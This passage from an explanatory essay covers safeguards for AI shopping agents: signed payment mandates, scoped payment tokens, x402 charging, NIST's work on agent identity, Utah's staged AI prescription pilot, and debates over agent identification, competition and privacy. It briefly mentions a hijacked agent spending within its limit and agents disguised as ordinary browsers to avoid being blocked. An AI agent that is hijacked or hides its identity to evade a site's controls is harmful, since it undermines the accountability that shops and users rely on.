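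The signatures give everyone evidence in a dispute. If the agent tries to pay $60, the shop or the payment company can see that the charge exceeds the limit and refuse it. If the agent buys poor paper for $39, the mandate shows that the customer authorised a purchase like this one, but not that the agent chose well. A hijacked agent could still waste up to $40. The protection therefore depends on how tightly the customer writes the conditions, and customers may write broad ones to save time.

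The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payment company Stripe released the same month, limits the credential itself. The agent passes on a payment token that works for one seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time. Sellers choose whether to support the protocol and can decline an order. The protocol avoids the conflict in the Amazon case because it includes only shops that want agents as customers.

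Coinbase's x402 protocol lets an outside system charge agents for access. When an agent requests a page or data, the server can reply with a price. The agent's software pays, usually in a digital currency tied to the dollar, and repeats the request. A website that would otherwise block agents could admit them for a fraction of a cent each. The protocol would also let a large platform charge a rival's agents more than its own.

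### Identity work at NIST

The US standards agency NIST has begun to examine how agents should deal with outside systems. In January 2026, its AI centre, CAISI, published the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, which covers agents whose actions cause lasting changes outside themselves. Among other things, CAISI asked how developers manage an agent's dealings with websites, login systems, other agents and people who never chose to use it, and how far methods for undoing unwanted actions have been put into practice. Comments closed on 9 March.

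In February, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. The paper proposed a project to show how companies could apply existing standards, including OAuth, to identify agents, control their access and keep records linking their actions to people. NIST accepted comments on the paper until 2 April.

Neither document is a standard, and companies can generally choose whether to follow NIST's guidance. Even a finished method for identifying agents would not settle the central question in the Amazon case, which is whether a shop must give an agent access.

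### A public authority grants an action in stages

Sometimes a government controls an affordance. A language model can write the text of a prescription, but a pharmacy can act on it only if the law allows. Utah has started to let an AI system issue valid prescriptions for one medical condition.

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes a trial, begun on 5 October, in which an AI system from Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines, but a renewal continues a treatment that someone has already chosen.

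Doctors' supervision decreases as the number of patients grows:

| Patients | What a doctor does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription before it takes effect |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample |

The closed list limits how much harm a bad decision can do, even if no doctor notices it. The reviews give the state evidence of how often the system is wrong before it relaxes control. As in other staged trials, though, rare mistakes may not show up by then. If the system made a serious mistake with one patient in 1,000, there would be about a 61% chance of seeing no such mistakes in the first 500 patients. Reviewing later samples and keeping dangerous drugs off the list therefore still matter.

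Utah's approach would be hard to copy for a general shopping agent. The state knows which company runs the system, what it may prescribe and how many patients it has treated, whereas a shop visited by an agent in a disguised browser doesn't know who runs the agent, what it is allowed to do or what it has done before.

### Accountability, competition and privacy

There is a good case for making agents identify themselves. Amazon argues that apps that buy from other businesses should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. If a shop can recognise an agent, it can investigate a run of strange orders, warn the agent's developer and block only the faulty version. Otherwise, it may have to either accept the risk or block real customers who behave like software.

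The comparison with delivery apps is less convincing. A delivery company sells many restaurants' food, while the Assistant carries out one customer's instructions in that customer's own account. Amazon also has a commercial reason to refuse, because an agent that goes straight to the cheapest paper avoids the advertisements and recommendations that a person would see. The appeals court found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, and wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

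The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in court, welcomed the ruling because large companies often use the CFAA against small ones that build useful tools. EFF says the risk of such legal action worries even developers who only make software for other people to run. Agent IDs could add to large companies' power. If a few of them issue the only IDs that shops accept, they will be able to decide which developers' agents can trade.

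But websites need some right to refuse agents. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), points out that operators must be able to fend off attacks, but that they will also claim more legal power to exclude people than they need. If they enforce restrictions through their terms of service, ordinary users could break a contract by sending an agent to a site without reading its rules. The ruling that protected Perplexity makes this more likely, because it treats the user as the one who enters the site.

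How much privacy a user loses depends on what the agent is doing. A shop already knows the name and address of a customer who logs in to buy paper, so it learns little more from finding out that he used an agent. But someone who sends an agent to read about an illness or a political party may have no account. If the agent uses the same ID on every website, the websites could combine their records and track that person's interests.

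Better design can reduce this loss of privacy. An agent could show a different ID to each website, along with proof that a trusted organisation knows who is responsible for it. That organisation would reveal the name only after a serious complaint. The website could then recognise a troublesome agent without knowing its user, although the user would have to trust the organisation with their name.

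Technical design can't solve the competition problem in the same way, because any signal that lets a shop recognise an agent also lets the shop block it. If shops can refuse every agent that identifies itself, developers have a reason to disguise theirs, and the honest ones lose business. A requirement to identify agents would therefore work better if dominant platforms could turn them away only for certain reasons. Security failures and false orders would be fair reasons, but protecting the platform's own shopping assistant would not. Someone would still have to judge which reason was the real one when a platform gave several, as Amazon did when it objected to Comet both over data security and because customers would miss its recommendations.
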